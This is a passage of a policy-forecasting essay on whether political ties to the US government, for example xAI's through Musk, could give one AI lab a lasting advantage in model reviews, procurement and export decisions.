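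Under Trump, xAI is the most obvious candidate for a political advantage because its owner, Elon Musk, has the closest personal tie to him. But the two fell out publicly in 2025, and xAI would lose much of the benefit when Trump left office. A lab whose leaders had backed the winner of the 2028 election could take its place. If the government favoured a different lab in 2029, that would be strong evidence that political ties mattered and that no lab had turned them into a lasting advantage.

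Political ties would matter little only if governments gave up much of their discretion. They are unlikely to do so while models can break into computer systems, because security agencies will want to act quickly and keep some decisions secret. Even under a well-designed safety law, the government would still buy from the labs and decide where they can export.

All three estimates could be wrong if AI automated AI research fast enough to put one lab far ahead. That lab's capability would outweigh its rivals' connections almost everywhere. The government would then have a stronger motive to control the lab or take a share in it, and the lab's relations with the president could matter more than they do now.

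The first useful evidence should arrive in 2027. If the White House reviews several labs' models, outsiders can compare the waiting times, provided the labs disclose when each review began. A difference of a few days would mean little, as it did in June. If one lab repeatedly waited a month longer than its rivals for reviews of similarly capable models, and officials gave no reasons, the chance of a decisive advantage would be well above 25%.
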